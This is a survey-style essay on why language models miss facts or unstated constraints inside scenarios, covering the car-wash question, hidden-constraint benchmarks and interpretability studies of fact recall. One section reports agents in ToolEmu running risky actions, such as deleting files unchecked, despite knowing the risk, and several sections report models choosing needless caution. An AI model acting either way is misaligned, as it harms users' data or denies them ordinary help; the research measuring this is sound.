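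Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, gave models the same cases with and without the guidance, which makes for a better comparison. On 3,200 cases that called for a written plan, 83.1% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's plans followed the guidance when the prompt left it out, and 96.2% did when the prompt included the relevant section. The remaining errors included relying on a striking symptom instead of a numerical cutoff and postponing something the guidance said to do immediately. Others came from strict grading of minor details. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded its own plans, though its ratings matched physicians' on 89% of 200 test cases.

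Models did worse with the full guidance document than with the relevant section, even though the document contained the same recommendations. Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute the worse performance to the document's advice for other patient groups and stages of treatment. As in KLEAR's A3 questions, the model had the right rule but had to choose it from several that could seem to apply.

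## Facts that a scenario needs but does not ask for

In the tests described so far, the wording of the question indicates which fact or rule is needed. "Which city does Alex go to?" mentions a city, and a question about a dismissal brings up employment law. Requests for everyday advice often contain no such cue. In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), but he needed to drive because the car had to be at the car wash.

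The need for the car is a hidden constraint, a condition that a scenario imposes without stating it. In Alex's story the missing fact is the answer itself, but the car prompt already contains both possible answers, and the missing fact only determines which one is right. The model therefore has to identify the fact as relevant on its own. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* connects this with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is how a reasoning program can tell which unstated facts are relevant.

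*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this error "salience bias" because the model responds to the stated distance and overlooks the unstated need for the car. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation. In Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash anyway, but still recommended walking.

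### Is the question too odd?

Wunderlich asked 53 models the question ten times each, through a service that sells access to them. Five models chose driving every time, and 33 never did. The company Rapidata then gave 10,000 people the same choice between two buttons, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven models did better.

Some people probably clicked without reading, but this can't easily explain all the wrong answers. Random clicks would land on "drive" as often as on "walk", so 57% of the participants would have had to guess. Many people must have made the same mistake as the models or understood the question differently.

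Someone who asks whether to walk or drive can usually do either, so a listener might instead assume that the car is already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5 told the user to walk there and then drive the car through, which would be good advice in that case. But most of the wrong answers don't suggest this reading, because they recommend walking to save fuel or time.

The objection is weaker for questions that people have checked in advance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, had five people judge every version of 141 everyday scenarios and kept the 100 on which at least four of the five agreed. One scenario that failed this check, even after a rewrite, has the same number as their original car-wash question. They don't say whether the raters disagreed about its answer or rejected it for another reason, such as unnatural wording.

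However, 16 other scenarios in which something has to be at the destination did pass, and models get many of these wrong too. In one, the question is whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the models chose driving only 46% of the time. Ambiguity therefore doesn't explain failures of this kind in general, though the viral question may be a poor test on its own.

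### How much the distance counts

Li and colleagues measured how the preference for walking changes with distance. They gave seven open models several phrasings of the car-wash question at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Instead of generating answers, they compared the probabilities of the two words:

$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score means the model favors walking at distance $d$. For comparison, the same models were asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. The table shows the results for four of the models.

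| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m | Score for car wash, 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it drives for coffee | Shortest tested distance at which it drives to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

At a distance of 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favours walking over driving by about 4,400 to 1 when the destination is a coffee shop and by about 130 to 1 when it is a car wash. The car wash greatly lowers the odds of walking, but not nearly enough to change the answer to driving.

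In all seven models, the score for the car wash fell with distance much as it did for coffee, only from a lower starting point. If the constraint alone decided the answer, the score would stay below zero and distance would not affect it. Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint shifts the decision without controlling it. GPT-OSS-120B gets the car wash right mainly because it has little preference for walking even when the errand is coffee.

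The similar shape of the curves is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two scores that fall with distance will be correlated, and a sensible person might also be surer about driving 50 kilometres than 50 metres. The amount by which the car wash lowers the score is stronger evidence, but the coffee question doesn't mention a car, so the word "car" could account for part of the difference.

The method also doesn't let the model think, which can change the result in either direction. With this method, GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving for all six phrasings of the car-wash question. In Wunderlich's ten runs, which also required it to give its reasoning, it chose driving only once.

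### Other hidden constraints

To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. In 142 of these, a hidden constraint rules out the tempting answer. The table shows the average accuracy of 14 models on each kind of constraint.

| Constraint | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: something must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5 |
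| Capability: the method can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0 |
| Validity: a precondition doesn't hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3 |
| Scope: the business doesn't offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9 |
| Procedure: a step or time limit gets in the way | The shop is closed | 81.7 |

Models handle most hidden constraints fairly well, but the car wash question belongs to the hardest type, presence questions. GPT-5.4 got 60.6% of these right and Llama 4 Scout got 29.4%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1%.

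Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, found a similar weakness with 100 short brainteasers in 20 categories. Questions with an unstated physical requirement, such as how to return a rental car to an office across the street, were among the hardest, with an average accuracy of 40% across eight models. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking, scored 80.3%. However, each category has only five questions, and there is no formal human baseline. Every model also got the same three questions wrong every time, which may mean those questions are flawed.

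Li and colleagues also varied the strength of the tempting cue in 19 of the HOB scenarios. Accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one, as expected if the cue distracts the model from the constraint. But in their published example, the strong version gives the distance to the car wash without saying that the person wants to wash a car, so walking could be the right answer. The weak version puts the car wash two miles away, a distance many people would drive anyway.

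### Right answers from caution

A model can also recommend driving for reasons unrelated to the constraint. In Wunderlich's first run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In ten later runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking each time.

A more common reason could be a general preference for the cautious option, which here means driving. To detect this, Li and colleagues compare two versions of the same scenario. The hidden constraint applies in one and not in the other, for example because the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Let $p_A$ be the share of answers that choose the cautious option when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ the share that choose it when the constraint is removed. They define selectivity and balanced accuracy as

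$$S = p_A - p_R \qquad\qquad B = \frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2}$$

Most tests report only $p_A$. The table shows how this can mislead, using three invented models.

| Invented model | Drives to wash the car ($p_A$) | Drives to buy a gift card ($p_R$) | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the constraint | 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| Always drives | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Always walks | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% |

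The first two models both get a perfect score on a test that only asks about washing the car. The gift card case shows that the second model never uses the constraint.

HOB included rewritten prompts without the constraint, but these differed from the originals by about ten words on average, so other changes could have affected the answers. The 100 scenarios that passed the human check form a stricter set called CORE-100, in which the two versions differ in length by at most two words. One pair differs only in replacing a couch with a lamp, which reverses the action people prefer because a couch is too heavy to carry.

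Li and colleagues tested ten models on CORE-100 in July 2026 and sampled seven answers to each question. The last column covers only the 16 presence scenarios, with the constraint in place.

| Model | Cautious when the constraint applies (%) | Cautious when it doesn't (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Correct on presence constraints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 93.8 | 96 |
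| DeepSeek R1 | 96 | 12 | 92.1 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 91.3 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 90.8 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99 | 19 | 89.7 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 23 | 85.7 | 69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90 | 25 | 82.6 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87 | 24 | 81.9 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 80.5 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 70.5 | 28 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 93.3 | Not reported |

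Each of the ten models was needlessly cautious more often than it missed a real constraint, so the usual score overstates how well they use the constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first place to fourth when the second version is also counted. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

Balanced accuracy weights the two kinds of error equally, but one may matter more to a user. Driving to buy a gift card when walking would do wastes a little fuel, whereas walking to the car wash leaves the car unwashed. Unnecessary caution matters here mainly because it makes a correct answer weaker evidence that the model used the relevant fact.

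Li and colleagues write that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem. This is true of GPT-5.4, which missed more than half of the presence constraints but no other constraints. The claim is harder to support for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got every presence question right in every attempt, although their training data may have included discussions of the viral question. The companies have released stronger models since July, but there appear to be no paired results for them yet.

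### Why prompting fixes shrink

Suppose an added instruction raises the share of cautious answers from 80% to 95% when the constraint applies, and from 20% to 35% when it doesn't. An ordinary test would show a gain of 15 points, but selectivity would stay at 0.6 because the instruction made the model more cautious by the same amount in both cases.

Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction clearly helped, which was asking DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal. This raised its selectivity by 0.041. Listing the conditions had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 when the constraint applied, but made it cautious 5 percentage points more often when it didn't.

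The same list of conditions had seemed to help on HOB, raising the share of all prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. GPT-5.4 improved both with and without the constraint, so greater caution can't fully explain the gain. The two tests also differ in their questions, answer format and grading. Llama 4 Scout's overall HOB score rose too, but its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on prompts where the constraint applied, the ones the instruction was meant to improve.

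A stronger instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the prompt was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 perform worse. Its rate of cautious answers rose by 31 percentage points in scenarios without the constraint, and it did no better in scenarios with the constraint.

A model that answers the viral question correctly on its own can also fail it when the surrounding prompt changes. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in 100 of 100 attempts when the prompt contained only a structured reasoning method called STAR. When the same method was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 attempts with one and 6 of 20 with the other. In the better of these two conditions, seven responses mentioned that the car must be at the car wash, but only two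 of those recommended driving. The study used word patterns to identify such mentions, so the counts are approximate. It didn't include a version of the question in which the car didn't have to be there, so it can't show whether STAR made the model more attentive to this constraint or just more inclined to recommend driving.

Stating the constraint works much better. Li and colleagues added to each scenario either a relevant clause, such as one saying the couch is far too heavy to carry, or an irrelevant one, such as one about the couch's fabric. The relevant clause raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 81% to 97% and GPT-5.4's from 90% to 97%. Models can usually act on the constraint once it is in the prompt, so most of these errors seem to come from failing to consider it or give it enough weight.

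### Looking for the constraint inside the model

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, argue that the relevant information is present inside the model but often doesn't reach the decision. They didn't test this by asking models whether a car must be present for a wash. Instead, they examined the hidden states of Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B in three ways:

1. They trained a probe to tell from the state at the end of a prompt whether the constraint applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen and 88.0% for GPT-OSS.
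2. They checked whether the probe's reading predicted how strongly the model preferred the right answer. The correlations were weak, at 0.125 for Qwen and 0.224 for GPT-OSS.
3. They took the hidden state from a prompt that states the constraint and put it into the model while it processed the original prompt. This made the right answer much more likely in Qwen, raising its log-odds by 6.4, but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS.

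The probe is weak evidence of knowledge. The study drew its scenarios from HOB, where the versions with and without the constraint often differ in many words. A probe could tell them apart by detecting mentions of errands, such as buying a gift card, in one kind of prompt. Even a perfect probe would show only that the model represents a difference between the prompts, not that it knows the car has to be there.

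The result of swapping hidden states in Qwen is more persuasive, because the inserted state lowered the log-odds of the right answer by only 0.8 when the constraint was absent. If the state had carried a ready-made preference for driving instead of information about the constraint, it should have pushed the model towards driving in that case too. The lack of an effect in GPT-OSS is harder to interpret because that model normally thinks before answering, so its next-word probabilities may be a poor guide to its eventual decision. The experiment also changed only one layer in each model.

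As in CORE-100, stating the constraint helped, raising accuracy across 14 models by 2 to 29 percentage points more than a neutral sentence did. Four prompting methods, including listing the conditions, raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points on average when the constraint applied, and lowered it by 42 to 48 points when it didn't.

That harm is probably exaggerated. On CORE-100, none of the same four methods changed Claude Opus 4.6's score on versions without the constraint by more than 4 points, whereas Li, Krishnan and Padman report losses of 32 to 40 points for this model. Their grader was another language model. Li and colleagues later found that a grader told about the original scenario's constraint rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to versions without it. The earlier study also reports an accuracy below zero, which is impossible, in its test of longer thinking. Both studies support the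 claim that prompting rarely solves the problem, but only the earlier one reports that it makes models drastically worse.

### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, asked agents about the relevant facts directly. Agents are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. A model may say that a command to delete every file on a computer is dangerous, and still run one while working on a task.

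The researchers ran agents in ToolEmu, an environment in which another language model imitates the tools, and collected 328 records of risky behaviour. They turned each record into three tests:

- **Knowledge:** The model reads a short summary and says whether the action is risky. In one example, a user's disk is nearly full and the agent deletes files without checking whether they are important.
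- **Identification:** The model reads the full record of instructions, actions and tool outputs, and answers the same question.
- **Execution:** The model takes over just before the risky action and continues the task. Another language model rates the safety of what it does from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

The table shows test pass rates, in percent, for five of the models. The last two columns show the results of repeating the execution test with the safeguards described below.

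| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety instructions | Execution with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7 | 88.4 | 18.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4 | 99.4 | 60.4 | 18.6 | 49.1 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 81.1 | 9.1 | 53.6 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 15.6 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8 | 78.4 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 45.4 |

More capable models did not have a clearly smaller gap between identification and execution. DeepSeek-R1, which thinks before it answers, failed the execution test about as often as several models that don't. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents.

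All 328 actions were risky, so a model that calls everything risky would get a knowledge score of 100%. A car-wash test without the gift card has the same weakness. The summaries also give the model the important detail, much as the extra clause in CORE-100 states the constraint. With the full record, the model has to find that detail itself, so the drop from knowledge to identification is unsurprising.

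The execution scores are worse than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations in which agents had already acted dangerously, and a model had to be completely safe to pass. Still, the drop is so large that the strict pass mark seems unlikely to explain all of it. In the execution test, the agent also has to consider safety without being asked, while it is trying to finish its task.

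Tang and colleagues used the models' better performance on direct questions to build a safeguard. Before the agent acts, an abstractor turns the detailed record into a short description like those in the knowledge test. A second copy of the same model, called the verifier, then checks the proposed action. If the verifier finds a risk, it explains the problem and the agent proposes a different action.

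Across eight models, the average pass rate on the execution test rose from 14% to 69%. Adding safety guidelines to the agent's instructions was enough to raise it to 45%, so more than half of the improvement did not require a verifier. This supports the idea that the agents had much of the necessary knowledge but needed prompting to use it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's helpfulness rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.99 without safeguards to 1.45 with the verifier, which suggests that the gain in safety did not come from refusing to do anything. But these ratings cover only the same risky situations. To measure how often the verifier blocks harmless actions, researchers would need to pair each situation with a safe one, such as a request to delete files that the user has already confirmed are worthless.

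### Problems that nobody points out

Professional work often depends on noticing something that the request doesn't mention. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 such tasks, which included the relevant facts but no hint about the type of problem. In one task, a buyer offers to acquire a company and allows only 48 hours to respond. Models tend to calculate whether the price is fair and miss that the short deadline suggests the buyer thinks the company is worth more. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 27.9% of the tasks.

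Maloo reports that the same models can explain the underlying ideas when asked directly, such as how an offer can reveal private information. The pass rate is low partly because an answer that fails any core requirement scores zero. Every task also contains a hidden problem, so a model that treats every deadline and competing offer as suspicious would have an advantage on KWBench.

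## How training and surrounding text affect recall inside the model

A model that names Nairobi as Kenya's capital when asked directly but misses it in a story must process the two prompts differently. Researchers can look for the difference by changing a hidden state as the model runs and checking whether the answer changes. Nobody appears to have done this for facts that models recall when asked directly but miss inside a scenario, but experiments on simpler prompts narrow down what could go wrong.

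### The path of a single fact

The usual account of factual recall dates from 2022 and 2023. *Before the Word* (2026) describes how Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the hidden states that matter for a fact. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is", then ran it again with random noise added to "Germany". They then restored hidden states from the first run, one at a time, to see which brought the answer back. They found that feed-forward networks in the middle layers process the subject and that the prediction forms in later layers.

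In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues described the steps in more detail. The model adds information about the country, which can include its capital, language and continent, to the hidden state at "Germany". Information about the requested relation moves to the last position in the prompt. Attention in later layers then extracts the matching attribute, Berlin, and moves it there.

*Relation Before Entity* (2026) examined the order in which the relation and the entity in a prompt take effect, using four models with 28 to 36 layers. It copied the hidden state at the last token of one prompt into another prompt and checked at which layers the answer switched. The relation took effect at the last position 10 to 16 tested layers before the entity did. Information about the entity was available early at the entity's own position but reached the last position late.

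In both the direct question about Germany's capital and Alex's story, "Germany" comes before "capital". Attention only covers earlier text, so the model has to add facts about Germany to its representation of that word before it processes the words that specify which fact is needed. This step should be much the same in both formats, so a failure in the story is more likely to occur later. The model may not link Alex's destination to Germany, or the wording may not make clear that the answer should be a capital. Other cues in the text may favour a different answer.

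### How a request triggers recall

The most detailed evidence about the signal comes from *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, which trained models in two stages. In the first, one copy of Pythia-410M learned 1,000 invented capitals only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another learned them in five forms, including a question, a dialogue and an instruction to name the capital. In the second, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new invented capitals, all written as statements.

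The researchers then asked for 300 of the new capitals in different ways. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight training runs.

| Request | After statements only | After five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| - Capital of X is | 94.8 | 98.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
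| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |

Both copies completed the statements almost perfectly, so they had learned the new capitals about equally well. The difference on the other requests must come from the first stage of training, before either copy had seen those capitals. The statements-only copy still scored zero on "- Capital of X:" after training four times as long on the new facts.

Practice with different facts helped too. After first-stage training on currencies, average accuracy on the two requests that end in "of X:" was 94.4%, compared with 1.2% after training on statements about capitals. Even practice with wrong capitals raised it to 68.1%. Some of what the model learned about responding to requests evidently didn't depend on the particular facts.

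But accuracy stayed low on the last two requests in the table, which share no pair of neighbouring tokens with the five practice forms. Rewording the relation also lowered the statements-only copy's accuracy, from 88.5% after "The capital city of X is" to 35.9% after "The seat of government of X is". A story about a traveller differs from an ordinary request more than any of these wordings do.

### Swapping the state before the answer

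The researchers use "context state" to mean the hidden state immediately before the answer. They took this state from a request that worked and inserted it into the failing request "- Capital of X:". The table shows the resulting accuracy in Pythia-410M at two layers.

| Source of the inserted state | Layer 4 (%) | Layer 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is", same fact | 96.3 | 77.9 |
| "The capital of X is", another fact | 95.1 | 70.1 |
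| "The currency of X is" | 94.6 | 75.7 |
| "The population of X is" | 92.8 | 73.5 |
| "The weather today is" | 73.4 | 1.8 |
| Random state of the same size | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The opposite swap, from the failing request into the working one, cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the state at the country's name instead of the context state had no effect at any layer tested. The model had clearly stored these capitals, but the list request failed to trigger their recall.

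Inserting a state from another fact worked almost as well as inserting one from the same fact, so the inserted state can't have supplied the answer. It doesn't seem to have specified the relation either, because the model still gave the capital when the state came from a request about currency. The words "Capital of X" were still in the prompt, and later layers could presumably use them. I think the context state is better understood as a cue to complete a stored fact than as a signal for one particular relation.

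At layer 4, much of this cue is the final word. The weather sentence restored 73.4% of the capitals, presumably because it ends in "is", the word that came before the answer throughout second-stage training. By layer 6, the weather sentence restored almost none, while sentences about an entity still restored capitals, so their states must contain more than the final word.

The researchers reproduced most of the effect with a single direction, which they calculated from the difference between "The value of X is" and "The value of X:". Adding this direction to the failing request's context state raised accuracy from zero to 92.1%.

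Other models depended less on this cue. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list requests after training on statements alone. Llama-3.2-1B, which Liu and colleagues tested on mediated queries, answered only 4.8% after the same training, but 99.7% after practice with the five forms. All of these facts were new, and each appeared in training about 11 times, in the same sentence. A real capital such as Nairobi appears in many kinds of text, so a complete failure is much less likely, but recall could still be weaker after some requests than others.

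### Does the story send a weaker signal?

In this experiment, putting an unrelated 30-token passage before each request did not change which requests succeeded. However, the request after the passage named both the country and the relation. In Alex's story, both are in the first sentence, and the question asks only which city Alex goes to.

The nine scenarios differ in whether the question names the relation, which allows a rough test. The questions about capitals, headquarters and spoken languages don't name it. In English, average accuracy on these three relations was 3.8 points lower in the scenario than on the direct question, compared with 0.2 points lower for the other six. The drop in accuracy was also larger for these three in each of the other four languages, by about two to three points.

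This fits the idea that recall depends on a clear request near the answer. The ambiguity about "the country's political capital" inflates the drop for capitals, but it can't explain the drops for headquarters and spoken languages. Native languages are an exception, because accuracy fell by 4.1 points even though the question mentions the "author's native language". With only one scenario per relation, the pattern is suggestive at best.

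The three solved examples in each prompt should also strengthen the signal, since they were presumably stories of the same type. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* gave its models no such examples. If both formats also kept KLAR's usual ending, "The answer is:", the final words would be the same and couldn't explain the difference, but the relation missing from the question still could.

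### Learning statements and questions together

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, studied the opposite order, with facts first and questions later. They wrote six-sentence biographies of 10,000 invented people, along with questions and answers about each person. They trained the model on the questions and answers for only half of the people, and used the rest to test whether it could answer questions about people who appeared in its training data only in biographies.

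In two-stage training, Llama 3.2 3B learned from all the biographies and then from questions about the first 5,000 people. In mixed training, it learned from the same biographies and questions in random order. On questions about the other 5,000 people, the two-stage model got 35.9% of the answers right and the mixed model 74.7%. For a Pythia model, the figures were 10.5% and 48.9%.

Both versions of Llama still completed more than 97% of the biographical facts in their original text, so forgetting can't explain the gap. The order of the facts in the biography is a better clue. The table shows Llama's accuracy on the questions in that order.

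| Attribute | Two-stage training (%) | Mixed training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9 | 89.0 |
| Birth city | 47.8 | 89.4 |
| University | 21.7 | 79.4 |
| Job | 19.1 | 74.5 |
| Employer | 16.4 | 64.8 |
| Blood type | 31.3 | 51.3 |

After two-stage training, accuracy fell steadily from birth date to employer. It rose for blood type, probably because there are only eight types to guess from.

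When the model learns someone's employer from a biography, it can learn to predict the employer from everything it has just read, including the person's name, birth date, birth city, university and job. A question supplies only the name. Mixed training rewards the model for forming an internal state from which it can predict the employer in both settings, while two-stage training first lets it depend on the full biography.

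Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a person's job from the model's hidden states. In the two-stage model, classifiers trained on states from questions transferred much worse to states from full biographies than they did in the mixed model. When the researchers replaced the biography with a single sentence about the job, the difference fell below ten percentage points. They conclude that the length of the preceding text, or the fact's position in it, matters more than whether the model reads a statement or a question.

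Those measurements show that similar states and flexible recall occur together, but not that one causes the other. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* provides causal evidence from a further experiment. While a model that had practised only statements learned new capitals, the researchers shifted its context state towards the states that other request forms produce. They kept the training text the same and removed the shift before testing. In Pythia-410M, accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, compared with 10.0% after random shifts of the same size. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose from 48.2% to 99.3%, but random shifts also raised it to 72.2%.

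Question-and-answer training therefore seems to help most when it comes before or while a model learns the facts. It helped much less when it came afterwards in the biography experiment, although the two studies used different models and texts. Developers usually add this training after a model has learned most of its facts, but the earlier training text already contains many questions.

Models may need separate training on mediated queries, with texts that use a fact without asking for it. Researchers could test this by adding stories like Alex's to the first stage, teaching new capitals as statements, and then testing recall of those capitals in stories. A small amount of this training might be enough. When 5% of the new facts also appeared in the five request forms, Pythia-410M's accuracy on list requests for the remaining facts rose from zero to 38.1%, and with 20% it rose to 74.4%.

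### Distracting text that contradicts nothing

An unrelated statement in the prompt can lead a model to answer a clear factual question incorrectly. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put such statements before requests for facts. Llama 3 8B answered "French" when asked for the original language of the film *A Secret*, but it answered "Japanese" when the prompt first said that Honda produces the Honda Civic. Nothing in the prompt contradicted the right answer.

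The study combined about 27,600 requests from 39 relations with 3,900 statements each. Llama's accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but 38.3% of its answers changed. Beyond the net drop of 4.1 percentage points, every right answer that became wrong was offset by a wrong answer that became right, so at most 21.2 of the 38.3 points were right answers that became wrong. The rest were changes to answers that were already wrong, including those where the model may not have known the fact and guessed from the statement.

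The researchers examined 500 answers that had become much more likely after the added statement, and 71.0% of them combined a recognizable feature of the statement with the kind of answer requested. In the film example, the request is for a language and Honda is associated with Japan, so the combined answer is Japanese.

Cheng and colleagues used a version of causal tracing and found two competing circuits, which are pathways through the network that favour different answers. One carries information from the request's subject to the last position, starting at about layer 8 of Llama's 32. The other carries information from the added statement and starts at about layer 17. Both circuits were active whichever answer the model gave, and the stronger one determined that answer.

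They then selected 1,000 prompts where the added statement had determined the answer, and stopped the last position from attending to that statement in layers 17 and 24. In 465 cases, the answer flipped to one based on the request. In another 1,000 prompts, where the request had determined the answer, making the model attend only to the statement in those layers flipped 225 answers to ones based on the statement. This is good evidence that the circuits compete, though more than half of the answers didn't flip.

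Llama 3 70B was no better than the 8B version at ignoring the statement, which determined the answer in about 24% of prompts for the 70B model and 25% for the 8B model. Similarly, the larger Gemma models missed more capitals in the story than the smallest one.

Alex's story contains weaker distractions than a sentence about Honda. It mentions only one country, and the right answer is there. The character's name could distract the model, but replacing invented names with real ones barely changed the overall results. The question calls for a city without specifying which kind, so a model could combine "city" with "Australia" and answer Sydney. The same process could explain why the scenario improved recall of manufacturers in English.

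### Text that contradicts what the model has learned

A prompt that says Poland's capital is London gives the model two candidate answers, and London may be the right one if the user wants the model to follow the text. *Memory vs. Context?* studied this choice and found that small changes to a prompt can affect how much weight a model gives to its memory. Because the study focused on this conflict, its results don't show how often a model would miss Warsaw in a story that doesn't contradict what it remembers.

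Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital when a standard question followed the false statement, but it did so for 95.0% of prompts that continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead.

Unrelated filler also had large effects, but not in a consistent direction. The researchers inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. In the 3-billion-parameter Ministral base model, it lowered that share by 38.8 percentage points. Extra text therefore does not always weaken memory, even in contradictory prompts.

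Misleading context also affects more capable models. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026), GPT-5.4 chose a false answer 49% of the time when the prompt simply asserted it.

### Linking the traveller to the country

The remaining possibility is that the model loses track of where Alex is. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts similar to mediated queries. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model must name Bob's city. To do so, it has to link Bob to Thailand and then recall Bangkok from its weights.

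They found that LLaMA 30B gives each person and the matching country a shared label, which they call a binding ID. Their description of a country's hidden state is

$$\Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f_A(a)$ represents the country $a$, and $b_A(k)$ is the label for pair number $k$. The state for a person has the same structure. To answer the question about Bob, the model finds the country whose label matches Bob's.

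To test this, the researchers swapped the labels of the two countries without changing the countries themselves. Accuracy fell from 99–100% to 0–3%, as expected if the model now linked Bob to France. Swapping the labels of the people had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to 97–99%. Random vectors made almost no difference.

Models have more trouble recalling linked items from longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on prompts that list up to 20 groups of linked items. Models find items at the beginning and end of a list mainly by position. Position becomes unreliable in the middle, so they rely more there on matching the name in the question or on a direct pointer to the answer. Liu's prompts probably contained four travellers, three of them in the solved examples. The traveller in the test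 story came last, which should make that link one of the easiest to recall.

Models seem to read a fact given in the prompt from the place where it first appears. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) gave models a dog's name and then asked for it. Replacing the hidden state at the name changed the answer, but replacing it at "dog" in the question had no effect. If the same holds for stories, a model asked about Alex would read the country from the first sentence and then have to recall its capital.

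A model can represent a link and still fail to use it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 models eight noun-action pairs, followed by 64 random tokens, and asked which action belonged to one of the nouns. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could sometimes read the right action from its hidden state. The probe's median success rate was 29%, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight actions.

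The researchers also moved the hidden state towards the action that the probe had read, without giving the probe the correct action. In a slightly different version of the task, this raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. The models must therefore have got some answers wrong because they didn't use available information. *Slot Machines* (2026) gives a possible reason. It found that models represent the current entity and the previous one separately, and that they can use information about the previous one for fewer purposes.

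But these tasks are much harder than following Alex to one country. Even with eight pairs and the random tokens, Qwen2.5-14B answered 97.9% of the questions correctly.

### Which explanation fits best?

Failed links are most plausible in the smallest models. LLaMA-1B named 122 native languages when asked directly but missed 22 of them (18%) inside the story, compared with 11% of capitals. The native-language story probably makes linking harder because it involves two people, the writer of a letter and the person who finds it.

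Gemma-3-12B shows the opposite pattern, missing only 2 of 128 native languages but 43 of 311 capitals. If it often confused the people in a scenario, it should have done worse on the letter. But an invented name suggests no language, so a model might get the letter right without working out who wrote it.

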